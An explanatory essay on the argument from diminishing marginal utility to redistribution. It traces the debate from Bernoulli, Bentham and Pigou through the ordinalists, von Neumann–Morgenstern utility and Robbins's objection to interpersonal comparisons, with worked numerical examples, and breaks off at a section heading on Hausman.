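# Comparing the Utility of Wealth Between People, and the Case for Redistribution

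## The argument from diminishing marginal utility to redistribution

The argument from diminishing marginal utility is a case for moving income or wealth from richer people to poorer ones. It starts from the observation that each extra pound tends to benefit its owner less than the one before. A pound therefore probably does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, so moving it from the rich person to the poor one would raise their combined wellbeing. This gives a government that wants the largest total wellbeing a reason to redistribute. The mathematics goes back to eighteenth-century work on gambling. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, applied the idea to legislation, and the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the argument its best-known form in the early twentieth century. Economists have disputed it ever since, especially after 1932, when Lionel Robbins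 denied that anyone could scientifically compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

### The terms

Utility commonly means either how well off a person is or how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. Bentham and Pigou used the first meaning, and the classical form of the argument also uses it, with utility understood as happiness, pleasure or satisfaction. Marginal utility is the utility a person gains from one more unit of something, here one more pound.

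Ordinal utility records only the order of a person's preferences, while cardinal utility also records how far apart the options are, and so whether one gain is larger than another. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Ng, 2024) illustrates the difference with three situations: your present one, the same with a harmless ant bite added, and being thrown into boiling water. Anyone can put these in order. Most people would also make the cardinal judgement that going from the ant bite to the boiling water is thousands of times worse than going from your present situation to the ant bite. An interpersonal comparison goes further and sets one person's gain or loss against someone else's. In Ng's example, your reluctance to exchange the ant bite for the boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as another person's reluctance to suffer the ant bite.

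Wealth, income and consumption are also different quantities. Wealth is what a person owns at a given moment, income is what they receive over a year, and consumption is the part of their resources they spend on living. Ng notes that the three coincide in the simple models without time that welfare economists often use. In practice they can differ widely. A retired couple may own a valuable house and have little income, and a young surgeon may have a high income and debts larger than her savings. The choice of measure can considerably change the size of the result. Pigou supposed that a man with twenty times another's income might consume only five times as much, because the rich save a larger share of their income. If wellbeing depends on consumption, the fivefold gap is the relevant one.

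### Bernoulli's curve and the modern formula

In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738; English translation 1954), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli asked how to value a gamble. The accepted method was to average the possible winnings. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that had equal chances of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average is 10,000 ducats, yet the poor man might sensibly sell the ticket for 9,000, and a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Bernoulli concluded that people should instead average the utility of the possible winnings, which depends on the recipient's circumstances.

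He then proposed a rule for how utility grows. A small gain brings utility in inverse proportion to what the person already possesses. If someone owns x and gains a tiny amount dx, the gain in utility is

dy = b · dx / x,

where b is a constant. Adding up these small gains produces a logarithmic curve, y = b ln(x/a), with a as the fortune the person began with. On this curve every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, whether from 100 ducats to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000.

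Bernoulli counted the ability to earn as part of "what a person possesses." A beggar who collects ten ducats a year would hardly give up begging for fifty, and if he would accept no less than a hundred, his wealth is a hundred ducats, although in ordinary speech he owns nothing. Bernoulli also admitted exceptions, such as a rich prisoner with 2,000 ducats who needs exactly 2,000 more to buy his freedom and so values that sum more than a poorer man does. He also granted that one ducat may matter more to some men than many ducats do to others who are less rich. He set such differences aside because his subject was a single individual at different levels of wealth. Redistribution involves at least two individuals, so anyone who uses his curve to argue for it has to account for these differences.

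Other curves are possible. Bernoulli quoted a letter of 1728 in which the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer had supposed that satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth, so that 40 million ducats bring twice the satisfaction of 10 million. Economists now usually write both curves as cases of one formula. For a person who consumes c,

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η),

and when η equals 1 the formula becomes u(c) = ln c. Marginal utility, the slope of the curve, is c^(−η). The Greek letter η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility: the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one percent. At η = 0 a pound is worth the same to everybody. Cramer's square root corresponds to η = 0.5 and Bernoulli's logarithm to η = 1. Higher values mean that the worth of money falls away faster.

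Suppose two people spend everything they receive, one with £200,000 a year and the other with £20,000, and the logarithmic curve describes the utility of both. Moving £1,000 from the first to the second lowers the richer person's utility by ln(200,000) − ln(199,000), or 0.0050. It raises the poorer person's utility by ln(21,000) − ln(20,000), or 0.0488, so the gain is about 9.7 times the loss.

In a rougher calculation, if one person has ten times the income of another, the last pound is worth 10^η times as much to the poorer person. The larger transfer gives slightly lower ratios because each pound transferred narrows the income gap.

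| η | Worth of the last pound to the poorer person, relative to the richer | Gain from the £1,000 transfer, relative to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.1 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 9.7 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 95 times |

Economists' estimates of η vary, but for any positive value, further transfers from the richer person to the poorer raise total utility until both have £110,000, when the last pound is worth the same to each. So if transfers cost nothing and everyone has the same utility curve, total utility is highest when everyone has equal wealth.

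### Bentham, Edgeworth and Pigou

Applying a theory of gambling to government required a reason to add people's utilities together and a reason to think that marginal utility diminishes for people in general. Bentham supplied the first by defining the community as a fictitious body made up of its members, and its interest as the sum of theirs.

Bentham set out the argument about wealth as a series of axioms in *Pannomial Fragments*, a late set of notes whose last sheets date from June 1831. More wealth brings more happiness, but nowhere near in proportion. He doubted that ten thousand times the wealth would in general bring even twice the happiness. Each further "particle" of wealth therefore adds less happiness than the one before, so moving £1 a year from someone with £100,000 a year to someone with £10 raises total happiness.

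In *Pannomial Fragments*, Bentham also claims that total utility falls if the same pound goes from the person with £100,000 to someone with £99,999. This looks like a slip, or at least an extra assumption. The transfer only makes the two people change places, so if they are alike, diminishing marginal utility implies that the total stays the same. To get a loss, Bentham must have been counting something more, presumably the pain of losing what one already had.

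Bentham concluded from these axioms that, considering only the immediate effects, a legislator setting up a new constitution would have sufficient reason to take from the richest "till the fortunes of all were reduced to an equality", or very nearly. The later effects reversed his conclusion. If people knew that the state meant to level fortunes, everyone with property would live in alarm. People would also have no incentive to work, because they could no longer count on keeping the fruit of their labour, and eventually there would be nothing to live on. *Pannomial Fragments* ultimately favours a distribution with very rich people at the top and many small, regular steps between them and the poorest.

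Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, an Irish economist of the next generation but one, made the problem mathematical. His early work shows how much hangs on the assumption that people are alike. As Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs it, Edgeworth's first book, of 1877, asked how to divide a fixed quantity of "stimulus", tied to material resources, so as to produce the most pleasure. He gave each sentient being a function

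π = k(f(y) − f(β)),

where y is the stimulus received, β is the threshold below which there is no pleasure, and k is the being's capacity for pleasure. The function f rises ever more slowly. The total is largest when an extra unit of stimulus would yield the same extra pleasure everywhere, that is, when k times the slope of f is equal for all. If everyone has the same k, that means equal shares. If they differ, the shares differ too, and with a logarithmic f a being with twice the capacity should receive twice the means.

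Edgeworth believed that people differ in their capacity for pleasure. He tied capacity to a being's place in the "order of evolution", so Mr Pongo, a gorilla famous at the time, would not count as much as a person. According to Baccini, he applied the same reasoning to human races, sexes and classes. In his 1877 book, the cultivated man has a greater capacity than the pauper. Edgeworth therefore used the mathematics that implies equality among identical people to support privilege, and Baccini argues that he built inequality into his theory from the start.

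Twenty years later, in *The Pure Theory of Taxation* (1897; reprint 1958), Edgeworth worked out the view that the sacrifice felt by taxpayers should be a dominant factor in how the state divides the tax burden. Economists associate him with the rule of least total sacrifice, under which the state raises revenue in the way that reduces taxpayers' total utility the least. This is easily confused with equal sacrifice, under which each taxpayer gives up the same amount of utility, but the two rules can produce very different tax bills. Suppose the state needs £50,000 from the same two people as before, and utility is logarithmic. Equal sacrifice takes the same fraction from each, about £45,500 from the richer and £4,500 from the poorer, and the utility losses add up to 0.52. If the richer person pays the whole £50,000, the total loss is 0.29.

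With more taxpayers, the state takes from the richest person until that person is level with the second richest, then from both until they are level with the third, and stops when it has raised enough. If the state may also hand money out, rather than only pay for things like roads and armies, and if people are alike and taxes do not change what they earn, the same rule requires it to keep redistributing until everyone has the same amount.

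Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (first edition 1920), stated the argument in the form that later economists attacked and defended. He argued that a transfer from a richer man to a poorer man "of similar temperament" must increase the sum of satisfaction, because it satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. Anything that gives the poor a larger absolute share of real income will therefore, in general, increase economic welfare, provided that it does not shrink the country's total real income, which Pigou called the national dividend.

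Pigou thought the case for redistribution was stronger than diminishing utility alone would make it. A good part of the pleasure of being rich comes from being richer than other people, and that part survives if the incomes of all the rich fall together. He conceded that the benefit would be seriously doubtful if rich and poor were two races with different mental constitutions, and that someone long used to poverty might waste a sudden rise in income. But he argued that people develop the capacity to enjoy a higher income given time, and if necessary a new generation with better education, so the transfers themselves gradually remove the difference in temperament.

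Pigou supported this with figures that he called a rough estimate. Just before the First World War, the richest ninth of the British population received nearly half of the national income, and 12,000 families received about a fifteenth. With gaps that wide, he considered it "practically certain" that shifting income towards the poor would increase welfare, so long as total income did not fall.

### The six premises

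The argument starts from the observation that money matters less to people who have more of it and concludes that the state should redistribute. It relies on six claims in between, each of which a critic can deny.

1. Marginal utility falls for each person. The curve has to bend in the right direction over the range of incomes in question, whatever happens in odd cases like that of Bernoulli's prisoner.

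2. Utility has a size. The £1,000 example subtracts one utility from another, and the difference has to mean something. If the numbers recorded only an order, c² would serve as well as ln c, since both rise with income, and with c² the same transfer would lower the total.

3. Sizes compare across people. Multiply all the richer person's utilities by ten and her loss becomes 0.0501, slightly more than the poorer person's gain of 0.0488. Her own preferences look the same on either scale, so the choice between the scales has to rest on something else.

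4. Differences between people do not upset the result. Even with a common scale, some people may get much more out of a pound than others, as Edgeworth believed. The argument can survive some variation, but it fails if the rich are better at turning money into wellbeing by a wide enough margin.

5. Transfers do not shrink the total too much. This is Pigou's proviso about the national dividend, and it is where Bentham turned back from equality. Taxes and benefits can change how much people work and save, and running them costs money.

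6. A larger total is a reason to act. The first five premises yield only a prediction about the sum of wellbeing. Someone could accept the prediction and still hold that people have a right to keep what they earned, or that it matters who receives the wellbeing as well as how much of it there is.

The second and third premises are distinct, though easily confused. A person's utility could have a definite size on a private scale even if nobody knew how to compare that scale with anyone else's. Some critics would rather avoid measuring utility and let a majority vote decide how much to redistribute, since a vote between two policies requires only that each voter know which one he or she prefers.

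## Whether utility has a size or only an order

Between about 1900 and 1940, most economists stopped believing that utility has a size. They also changed the word's meaning from satisfaction to a record of what a person prefers. The word has the newer meaning here until the discussion returns to happiness.

### Why demand theory needs only an order

Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the 1890s, used amounts of utility to explain what people buy. A shopper spreads her money so that the last penny spent on each good adds the same utility, since otherwise she could gain by moving a penny from one good to another. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist at Lausanne, found that he could explain her choices without these amounts. He used indifference curves, which join the combinations of two goods that a person likes equally well. The shopper picks the affordable combination on the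 highest curve, so predicting her choice requires knowing which curves are higher, but not by how much.

Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, rebuilt the theory of demand on this basis. They noted that one could number a person's successively better positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and the person's behaviour would fit both series equally well. Any increasing transformation of the numbers, meaning any change that preserves their order, describes the same choices.

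Suppose a shopper has £12 to spend on tea at £1 a packet and bread at £2 a loaf. If x packets and y loaves give her a utility of xy, she buys six packets and three loaves. She buys the same if her utility is (xy)² or ln(xy), because all three formulas rank the combinations identically. But if she has three loaves, each further packet of tea adds a constant amount to xy, a growing amount to (xy)² and a shrinking amount to ln(xy). So whether her marginal utility of tea is constant, rising or falling depends on which formula the economist uses.

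Hicks and Allen therefore replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the quantity of one good that would exactly compensate a person for losing a little of another. For this shopper, this rate is half a loaf per packet of tea under every formula. They replaced diminishing marginal utility with the assumption that the more tea she takes in exchange for bread, the less bread she would give up for another packet.

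That assumption is enough for a theory of demand, but it cannot support the argument for redistribution. It concerns one person trading between two goods, with a given stock of each. The redistribution argument compares the utility of an extra pound at an income of £20,000 with its utility at £200,000, and Hicks and Allen called comparisons of marginal utility across different stocks indefensible.

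If x² replaces ln x in the transfer example, where x is income in thousands of pounds, incomes keep the same ranking. But the poorer person's utility now rises by 41, from 400 to 441, while the richer person's falls by 399, from 40,000 to 39,601. The transfer now lowers total utility by 358, although neither person's preferences have changed. So the idea of diminishing marginal utility has no meaning if utility only ranks incomes.

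The order of utilities is enough to compare a few gains. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, points out that when one gain contains another, the larger one stays larger under every increasing transformation. Going from £20,000 to £200,000 is a bigger improvement than going from £20,000 to £21,000 under any utility numbers that rise with income. But the order can't show which of two changes is larger when they cover separate parts of the scale, as the recipient's gain and the giver's loss do in the £1,000 transfer.

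In *Value and Capital*, Hicks based the ordinalist case mainly on Occam's razor: economists can explain markets without quantities of utility, so they do better without them. The ordinalists did not claim to have proved that utility has no size. Hicks added that anyone with other grounds for believing in a quantitative measure could keep it, and that a utilitarian in philosophy had every right to be one in economics. Edgeworth had defended measurable utility partly because theories of public finance relied on it, and Hicks answered that those theories could survive as a special case resting on "a particular ethical postulate". Defenders of redistribution can use this concession, since their argument is not a theory of what people buy.

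### The Austrian law of diminishing utility

The Austrian school of economics, which began with the Viennese economist Carl Menger, accepts diminishing marginal utility but holds that utility has only an order, not a size. Murray Rothbard, an American member of the school, explained this position in a text the Mises Institute published as *Utility Theory*. He ranked five eggs above four, four above three, and so on down to one egg. Below the single egg he placed the second egg, then the third, the fourth and the fifth. Because these are only ranks, in Rothbard's view the value of four eggs is not the sum of four smaller values, and total utility does not exist.

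The reasoning behind the law is that a person puts the first unit of a good to its most urgent use and each further unit to a less urgent one. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a theorem of formal logic. In a simplified version of the paper's example, Robinson Crusoe has three units of water and ranks its possible uses in the order drinking, cooking, washing and gardening. He drinks, cooks and washes, and if he loses a unit, he gives up washing. The marginal utility of water is defined as the lowest-ranked use the stock serves. This is cooking when he has two units and washing when he has three, so marginal utility falls as the stock grows.

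Ludwig von Mises, Rothbard's teacher, held that the idea of human action already implied this law. Komendarczyk and colleagues found that a formal treatment needs five further premises. Each unit goes to at most one use, and only to a use it can serve. Units of a good are interchangeable. At least one good is too scarce to serve every use it could. Nobody gives a unit to a lower-ranked use while a higher-ranked use that the good could serve is left unserved. They regard these premises as part of what Mises meant by rational action.

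The theorem does not contradict the x² example, because it ranks washing below cooking as a use for one unit of water but does not measure how much utility each adds. Suppose we give Crusoe a utility of 1 for drinking alone, 4 for drinking and cooking, and 9 for all three, with drinking and washing somewhere between 1 and 4. These numbers match his whole ranking, yet the second unit adds 3 and the third adds 5.

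The choice of unit also matters. A man who needs thirty logs for a cabin cannot build it with twenty-nine, so his thirtieth log seems worth far more than his first. Komendarczyk and colleagues avoid this by counting all thirty logs as one unit. Bernoulli's prisoner could likewise count the 2,000 ducats he needs to buy his freedom as one unit. But a government that transfers £1,000 chooses the amount itself, and that amount may not match any unit in the recipient's plans.

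The Austrian law supports the conclusion that a person who loses a little money will cut their least urgent spending first. It might also support a conclusion about transfers between people if rich and poor shared a single ranking of wants that could be compared across them. A transfer could then satisfy a more urgent want in place of a less urgent one, and nobody would need to know the size of either utility. In the formal system, however, every ranking belongs to one actor at one moment, and no axiom connects Crusoe's washing with another person's drinking. Even a shared ranking would not be enough to judge a transfer that met one urgent want but left three lesser ones unmet. The system also does not yet cover money, which Komendarczyk and colleagues leave to future work.

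### Numbers from gambles

In the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that cardinal utilities can be recovered from choices. Their method uses only a person's preferences between gambles, not reports of feelings. For incomes between £20,000 and £200,000, the construction goes as follows.

1. Assign £20,000 the number 0 and £200,000 the number 1.

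2. Pick an income in between, such as £63,200. Offer the person a choice between having it for certain and a gamble with probability p of £200,000 and otherwise £20,000.

3. Adjust p until the person is indifferent, and let that p be the utility of £63,200. Someone who follows Bernoulli's logarithmic curve is indifferent at p = ½, although the gamble pays £110,000 on average.

4. Repeat this for other incomes, and value any gamble by the average utility of its prizes.

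The last step requires that the person can rank all gambles consistently and that some value of p produces indifference in step 3. The most important assumption is independence, which means that replacing one prize in a gamble with something the person likes equally well leaves the gamble equally good. For example, in a gamble with equal chances of £63,200 and £200,000, we can replace the £63,200 with its equivalent, an even chance of £20,000 or £200,000. The person now has a ¾ chance of £200,000 and a ¼ chance of £20,000, and ¾ is also the average of the original prizes' utilities, ½ and 1. We can reduce every gamble in this way to a single chance of the best income, and the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher chance.

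The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Any scale u′ = a + bu, with b positive, predicts the same choices, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius measure the same temperatures. Squaring the utilities, however, changes the predictions. The utility of £63,200 would fall from ½ to ¼, while the even gamble between outcomes with utilities 0 and 1 would still average ½, so the squared scale would wrongly predict that the person takes the gamble. The scale is therefore unique apart from its zero point and its unit.

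This gives the £1,000 example a meaning in terms of choice. A person might face a choice between an even chance of £20,000 or £200,000 and an even chance of £21,000 or £199,000, which have the same average. If they prefer the narrower gamble, then on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale they gain more utility from an extra £1,000 at £20,000 than they lose from giving up £1,000 at £200,000. Someone with the x² curve would choose the wider gamble, so the two curves no longer describe the same person.

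### Falling wellbeing or dislike of risk

Ann and Ben make the same choices between gambles. Ann's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of her income, and she picks the gamble with the highest average wellbeing. Ben gets the same wellbeing from each extra pound whether he is rich or poor, but he is cautious, so he ranks gambles by the average logarithm of his wellbeing. Both are indifferent between £63,200 and the even gamble, and the construction assigns both a logarithmic curve. Yet moving £1,000 from a rich person to a poor one would raise total wellbeing if both were like Ann, and leave it unchanged if both were like Ben.

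Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, explain how the numbers can be cardinal and still leave this open. The scale is unique only if we agree to represent preferences by average utility. The preferences themselves only rank gambles, and the exponential of average utility represents that ranking equally well. The axioms don't imply that differences on the scale measure strength of preference, let alone wellbeing. According to Baccelli and Mongin, much of the post-war argument about von Neumann and Morgenstern arose because economists missed this distinction.

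Ng, in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* (1997), lists Kenneth Arrow and William Baumol among the leading economists who questioned whether the new utility had anything to do with utility in the old sense of subjective wellbeing. Frank Hahn and Paul Samuelson could not see why the proper distribution of income should depend on how people feel about risk. Ng replies that the two utilities are the same. He derives this from axioms no stronger than the usual ones and the observation that people cannot perceive very small differences. If he is right, a person's aversion to risk shows how quickly their marginal utility of income falls.

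Ben satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions, so only the assumptions Ng adds can rule him out. People's senses are certainly limited, but it is less clear that a reasonable person must care about risk only through its effect on average wellbeing. Ben's extra caution about ending up badly off is not obviously a mistake. This matters for Harsanyi's theorem, which builds a social ranking from these utilities, and for economists who estimate η from risky choices. If people are more cautious than their wellbeing alone would warrant, such estimates exaggerate the gain from redistribution.

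Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, though on average both cost more than they pay back. A utility curve that keeps flattening as income rises explains the insurance but not the tickets. In *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948), Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed a curve that flattens at low incomes, steepens over a middle stretch and flattens again at high incomes. They suggested that the steepening stretch corresponds to a move into a higher social class. A worker might refuse a fair bet that could only make him somewhat better off than his workmates, but accept one that offered a small chance of leaving their class.

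If this curve measures wellbeing, the first premise of the redistribution argument fails in the middle of the curve. Suppose marginal utility rises between £30,000 and £60,000. Then taking £1,000 from someone with £55,000 and giving it to someone with £35,000 would lower total wellbeing. Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, objected in 1952 that people on the part of the curve where marginal utility rises would also welcome large fair bets with equal chances of winning and losing, which few people do. He thought the bends in the curve move with the wealth a person is used to.

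People may also buy lottery tickets because they enjoy the game or misjudge tiny probabilities. Rothbard noted that even the defenders of the von Neumann–Morgenstern method do not apply it to people who like or dislike gambling for its own sake. These explanations can reconcile lottery purchases with a flattening utility curve. But people could likewise buy insurance out of anxiety or error, which would make it weaker evidence that marginal utility falls.

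### Felt intensity and the ordinalist reply

Ng's other argument for cardinal utility, which does not depend on gambles, is that people can tell that some of their preferences are much stronger than others, as his ant bite example was meant to show. The economist Hal Varian had asked in a textbook what it could mean to like one bundle of goods twice as much as another. He considered tests such as whether someone would run twice as far or wait twice as long for it, and found none compelling. Ng answers that people ultimately want happiness, so the bundle is worth twice as much if it brings twice as much happiness. Paying twice as much would not show this, because money is only a means and its marginal value falls.

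Ng adds that happiness has a natural zero, the state of neither enjoying nor suffering. He grants that people often cannot judge how strong their preferences are, but points out that they may also be unable to tell which of two differently shaped containers holds more water, and volume is still a quantity. He compares using Occam's razor against measurable utility to telling a man to shave off his moustache because he does not need it for eating, when he keeps it for his looks.

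Some ordinalists accepted part of this. Pareto had suggested that a consumer may know whether one change pleases her more than another, but he considered such judgements too imprecise for science. The Polish economist Oskar Lange took up the idea in 1934, and the mathematician Franz Alt supplied axioms under which consistent judgements of this kind produce a cardinal scale. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) traces today's concept of cardinal utility to these discussions within the ordinalist movement. Robbins, too, admitted that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred the Holbein to a Munnings.

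Ordinalists reply that nobody can observe such judgements in choices. Allen wrote in 1935 that they rest on introspection or on asking people about their experiences. Rothbard concluded that they belong to psychology and are irrelevant to economics. He thought prices could explain Robbins's example of the paintings. Someone might pay $10,000 for the Rembrandt, $8,000 for the Holbein and $20 for the Munnings, and all these sums fit into one ranking. But the gaps of $2,000 and $7,980 measure differences in utility only if every dollar is worth the same to the buyer, and the argument for redistribution depends on that being false.

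The reply is reasonable as a rule about which evidence a theory of markets should use. But it gives no reason to think that felt differences are unreal, and anyone deciding on a tax may well want to know about them. Ng is more convincing on whether utility has a size at all. But his examples work because the differences are enormous, and they do not show how quickly the value of a pound falls between incomes of £20,000 and £200,000. Finding that out requires measurements of people at different incomes.

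### One scale for each person

Suppose that both people in the £1,000 example have cardinal scales, and that the logarithmic curve correctly describes how each one's wellbeing changes with income. We can still replace the poorer person's scale with a₁ + b₁ ln x and the richer person's with a₂ + b₂ ln x, where b₁ and b₂ are any positive numbers. The transfer then changes the total by

0.0488 b₁ − 0.0050 b₂.

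The zero points a₁ and a₂ have dropped out because a transfer involves only changes, but the units b₁ and b₂ remain. The total rises if b₂ is less than about 9.7 times b₁, and falls if it is more. Changing b₂ doesn't alter the richer person's choices between gambles, and a pleasure that feels twice as strong to her as another is still twice as strong on the new scale. The same holds for the poorer person and b₁. Their choices and introspection, however careful, therefore cannot determine the ratio between the two units.

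## The objection that one person's satisfaction cannot be compared with another's

Lionel Robbins, a professor at the London School of Economics, argued that no scientific evidence could show how large one person's unit of utility is relative to another's. He wrote mostly about satisfaction, so "utility" here means satisfaction, its older sense, except where a writer ties it to preferences.

### Robbins's missing test

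Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, began by restating the argument he meant to attack, which he thought the great majority of English economists accepted as axiomatic. The argument is that people value extra income less the more they have, so a rich man's marginal utility of income is lower than a poor man's, and transfers from rich to poor are therefore "economically justified".

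He objected to extending the comparison from one person at two incomes to two different people. Economists derive diminishing marginal utility from the way one person ranks the uses of scarce means. When a customer buys a loaf for sixpence, the theory of exchange assumes that she ranks the loaf above anything else sixpence would buy, and that the baker ranks the sixpence above the loaf. An economist can compare the two rankings and explain the sale without knowing whether the customer or the baker gains more satisfaction from it.

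Robbins then contrasted two disagreements. If two observers dispute whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask A, or offer him the choice and watch what he does. But if they dispute whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking would not settle it, because A and B might each claim to have more satisfaction at the margin. A blood test would not measure their satisfaction, and neither man can learn what is going on in the other's mind by introspection. Robbins concluded that there is no way to compare the satisfactions of different people.

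Robbins acknowledged that people make such comparisons all the time, but he thought the variety of their assumptions showed that the assumptions were conventions. Western democracies assume for tax purposes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, much as courts assume that they are equally responsible for their actions. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of an inferior caste. We might laugh at him, or tell him that his view leads to civil strife and unjust privilege, but Robbins thought we could not show that he was wrong. A factor of ten is just enough to reverse the result of the £1,000 example, where the break-even point is about 9.7.

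Robbins was willing to assume, for convenience, that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and he firmly believed that modern societies that assume anything else are inherently unstable. But he objected to economists presenting this convention as a finding. Without that assumption, he argued, they could not claim scientific support for the view that a graduated income tax does less harm than a poll tax.

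### The 1938 clarification

Many readers thought Robbins was telling economists to stay out of politics. According to Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, the Oxford economist Roy Harrod warned in 1938 that Robbins's standards would leave the economic adviser "completely stultified". Robbins answered in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938; reprinted 1997) that the practical implications of their disagreement were very slender. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the reply at length. Robbins called his own approach to politics "provisional utilitarianism", and he was morally revolted by most political calculations that did not treat people as equals.

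Robbins wanted economists who claim that a transfer increases social welfare to add the condition that people have equal capacities for satisfaction. He was happy for them to make this assumption and work out its consequences. He denied only that it came from science, and he quoted the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons: "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind".

Bentham had held a similar view. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes his remark that one might as well add 20 apples to 20 pears as add one man's happiness to another's. Bentham still added people's happiness together, because he thought political reasoning would come to a standstill otherwise.

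The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 2002 that Robbins had persuaded the whole economics profession that comparisons between people are "meaningless". Putnam suggested that a democratic consensus could settle cases such as whether a thousand dollars means more to someone close to starvation than to Bill Gates. Mises Wire points out that Robbins would have agreed.

### Meaningless, unverifiable or a value judgement

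Critics might object in three ways to the statement that the poorer person gains more from the £1,000 than the richer person loses. One might say that it is meaningless, and so neither true nor false. Another might say that it is true or false but that nobody can find out which. A third might say that it expresses a value judgement about how much each person's satisfaction ought to count. Economists often fail to distinguish these objections, which need different answers. Better measurement might help if the problem is verification, and an ethical argument might support a value judgement, but neither would help if the statement had no meaning.

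Pareto took the strongest position. He called different people's utilities heterogeneous quantities and said that a sum of them "has no meaning" (quoted in Drakopoulos, 1989, *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*). But when he discussed distribution in a collectivist society, he assumed that the problem had been solved.

Rothbard also rejected comparisons outright. The usual Austrian reason, as given on the blog Neil's Economics (2018), is that utility is subjective and can only be ranked, so people have no common unit for it. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), Rothbard concluded that economists can say a voluntary exchange raises social utility, because both sides choose it, but can never say this of a tax, because the taxpayer loses. By the same rule, they could not say that abolishing a tax-funded pension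 raises social utility, because the pensioner would lose.

Robbins's wording fits the claim that comparisons are unverifiable. He wrote that the redistribution argument makes assumptions that nobody can ever verify, "whether they are true or false", and a meaningless assumption could be neither. But he also called comparisons "essentially normative", and in the preface to his second edition (1935) he described them as judgements of value. Scarantino notices that Robbins moves from treating comparisons as conventions to treating them as value judgements. This move is a mistake, because a claim can be about a fact even if nobody can verify it, as with a guess about what Julius Caesar ate on the morning he crossed the Rubicon.

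Some economists agreed with Robbins that comparing people's satisfaction is a value judgement, but made such comparisons anyway. Tibor Scitovsky, a Hungarian-born economist, wrote in 1951 that economists should use them in advising on policy. He pointed out that preferring prosperity to depression is also a value judgement.

### Evidence about other minds

The Oxford economist Ian Little held that comparisons are judgements about the real world, because they rest on observation or introspection. Ng similarly calls them "subjective judgements of fact". They seem right that a comparison is a factual claim. Two doctors who disagree about which patient is in more pain will talk about injuries and behaviour, not about justice. Someone can also believe that an aristocrat enjoys a good wine more than a labourer would, yet think that the labourer should have it.

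The most common reply to Robbins's demand for evidence is that we already know a good deal about other minds. We know from experience that burns hurt, we see other people flinch and cry out when they burn themselves, and we know that they have the same kind of nerves. So we infer that they feel pain, and that a deep burn hurts them more than a graze hurts us. Independent Indian's *10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) calls Robbins's scepticism "a species of solipsism", the doctrine that one can know no mind but one's own. A writer quoted in Club Troppo's *Interpersonal comparisons of welfare* (2005) likens denying that any such comparison is possible to doubting that other minds exist.

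The charge of solipsism goes too far. Robbins never doubted that B has satisfactions, and he was willing to take A's word about what A prefers. One can be certain that a friend is enjoying a meal without knowing how much. But Robbins applied his standard unevenly. A reader of the economics site Econlib (2015) observed that the arguments against comparing two people also seem to count against comparing one person at two times. A woman who used to be poor cannot introspect her earlier mind and has only her memory of what a pound meant to her then.

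The economist John Harsanyi stated the principle behind our inferences about other people's minds. When two people have similar preferences and express their reactions in similar ways, we may assume that similar situations give them the same utility. This is a reasonable answer to the visitor from the superior caste. He laughs, eats and grieves like everyone else and has the same kind of brain, yet he claims a tenfold difference for which nobody knows a cause. We cannot prove him wrong, but scientists do not usually accept a large, unexplained difference just because nobody has ruled it out.

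The principle gives less guidance about people who differ. If one patient groans and another lies still, the quiet one may feel less pain or may only show less. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), Pigou thought we could presume that the same goods bring similar satisfaction to representative citizens of Birmingham and Leeds, though not to any two individuals. But the case for redistribution requires comparing rich people with poor people, who differ in upbringing and habits far more than the residents of those two cities do. Shared biology therefore makes it hard to believe that one person gets ten times as much satisfaction as another from the same goods, though it does not show that they get exactly the same amount.

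The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Judging Interpersonal Interests* (1986) that we cannot attribute preferences to other people without already having a basis for comparing them. We work out what a stranger wants from what she does and says, but many combinations of beliefs and desires would explain the same behaviour. If she carries an umbrella on a dry day, she may expect rain and hate getting wet, or she may expect sunshine and like umbrellas. To choose between these explanations, we have to assume that she mostly believes and wants what we would in her place, which means using our own values as a common standard.

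Davidson gives a good reason to doubt that we could know another person's preferences in detail without having any idea how they compare with ours. But his argument doesn't show how large her units of utility are relative to ours. Even if we know everything the richer person wants and every gamble she would accept, we can multiply all her utilities by ten and they will still describe the same preferences. Davidson could answer that we interpreted her by assuming that her units are about the same size as ours. But Robbins could accept that assumption as a convention that makes it possible to understand other people.

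### Hausman's doubts about comparing preferences

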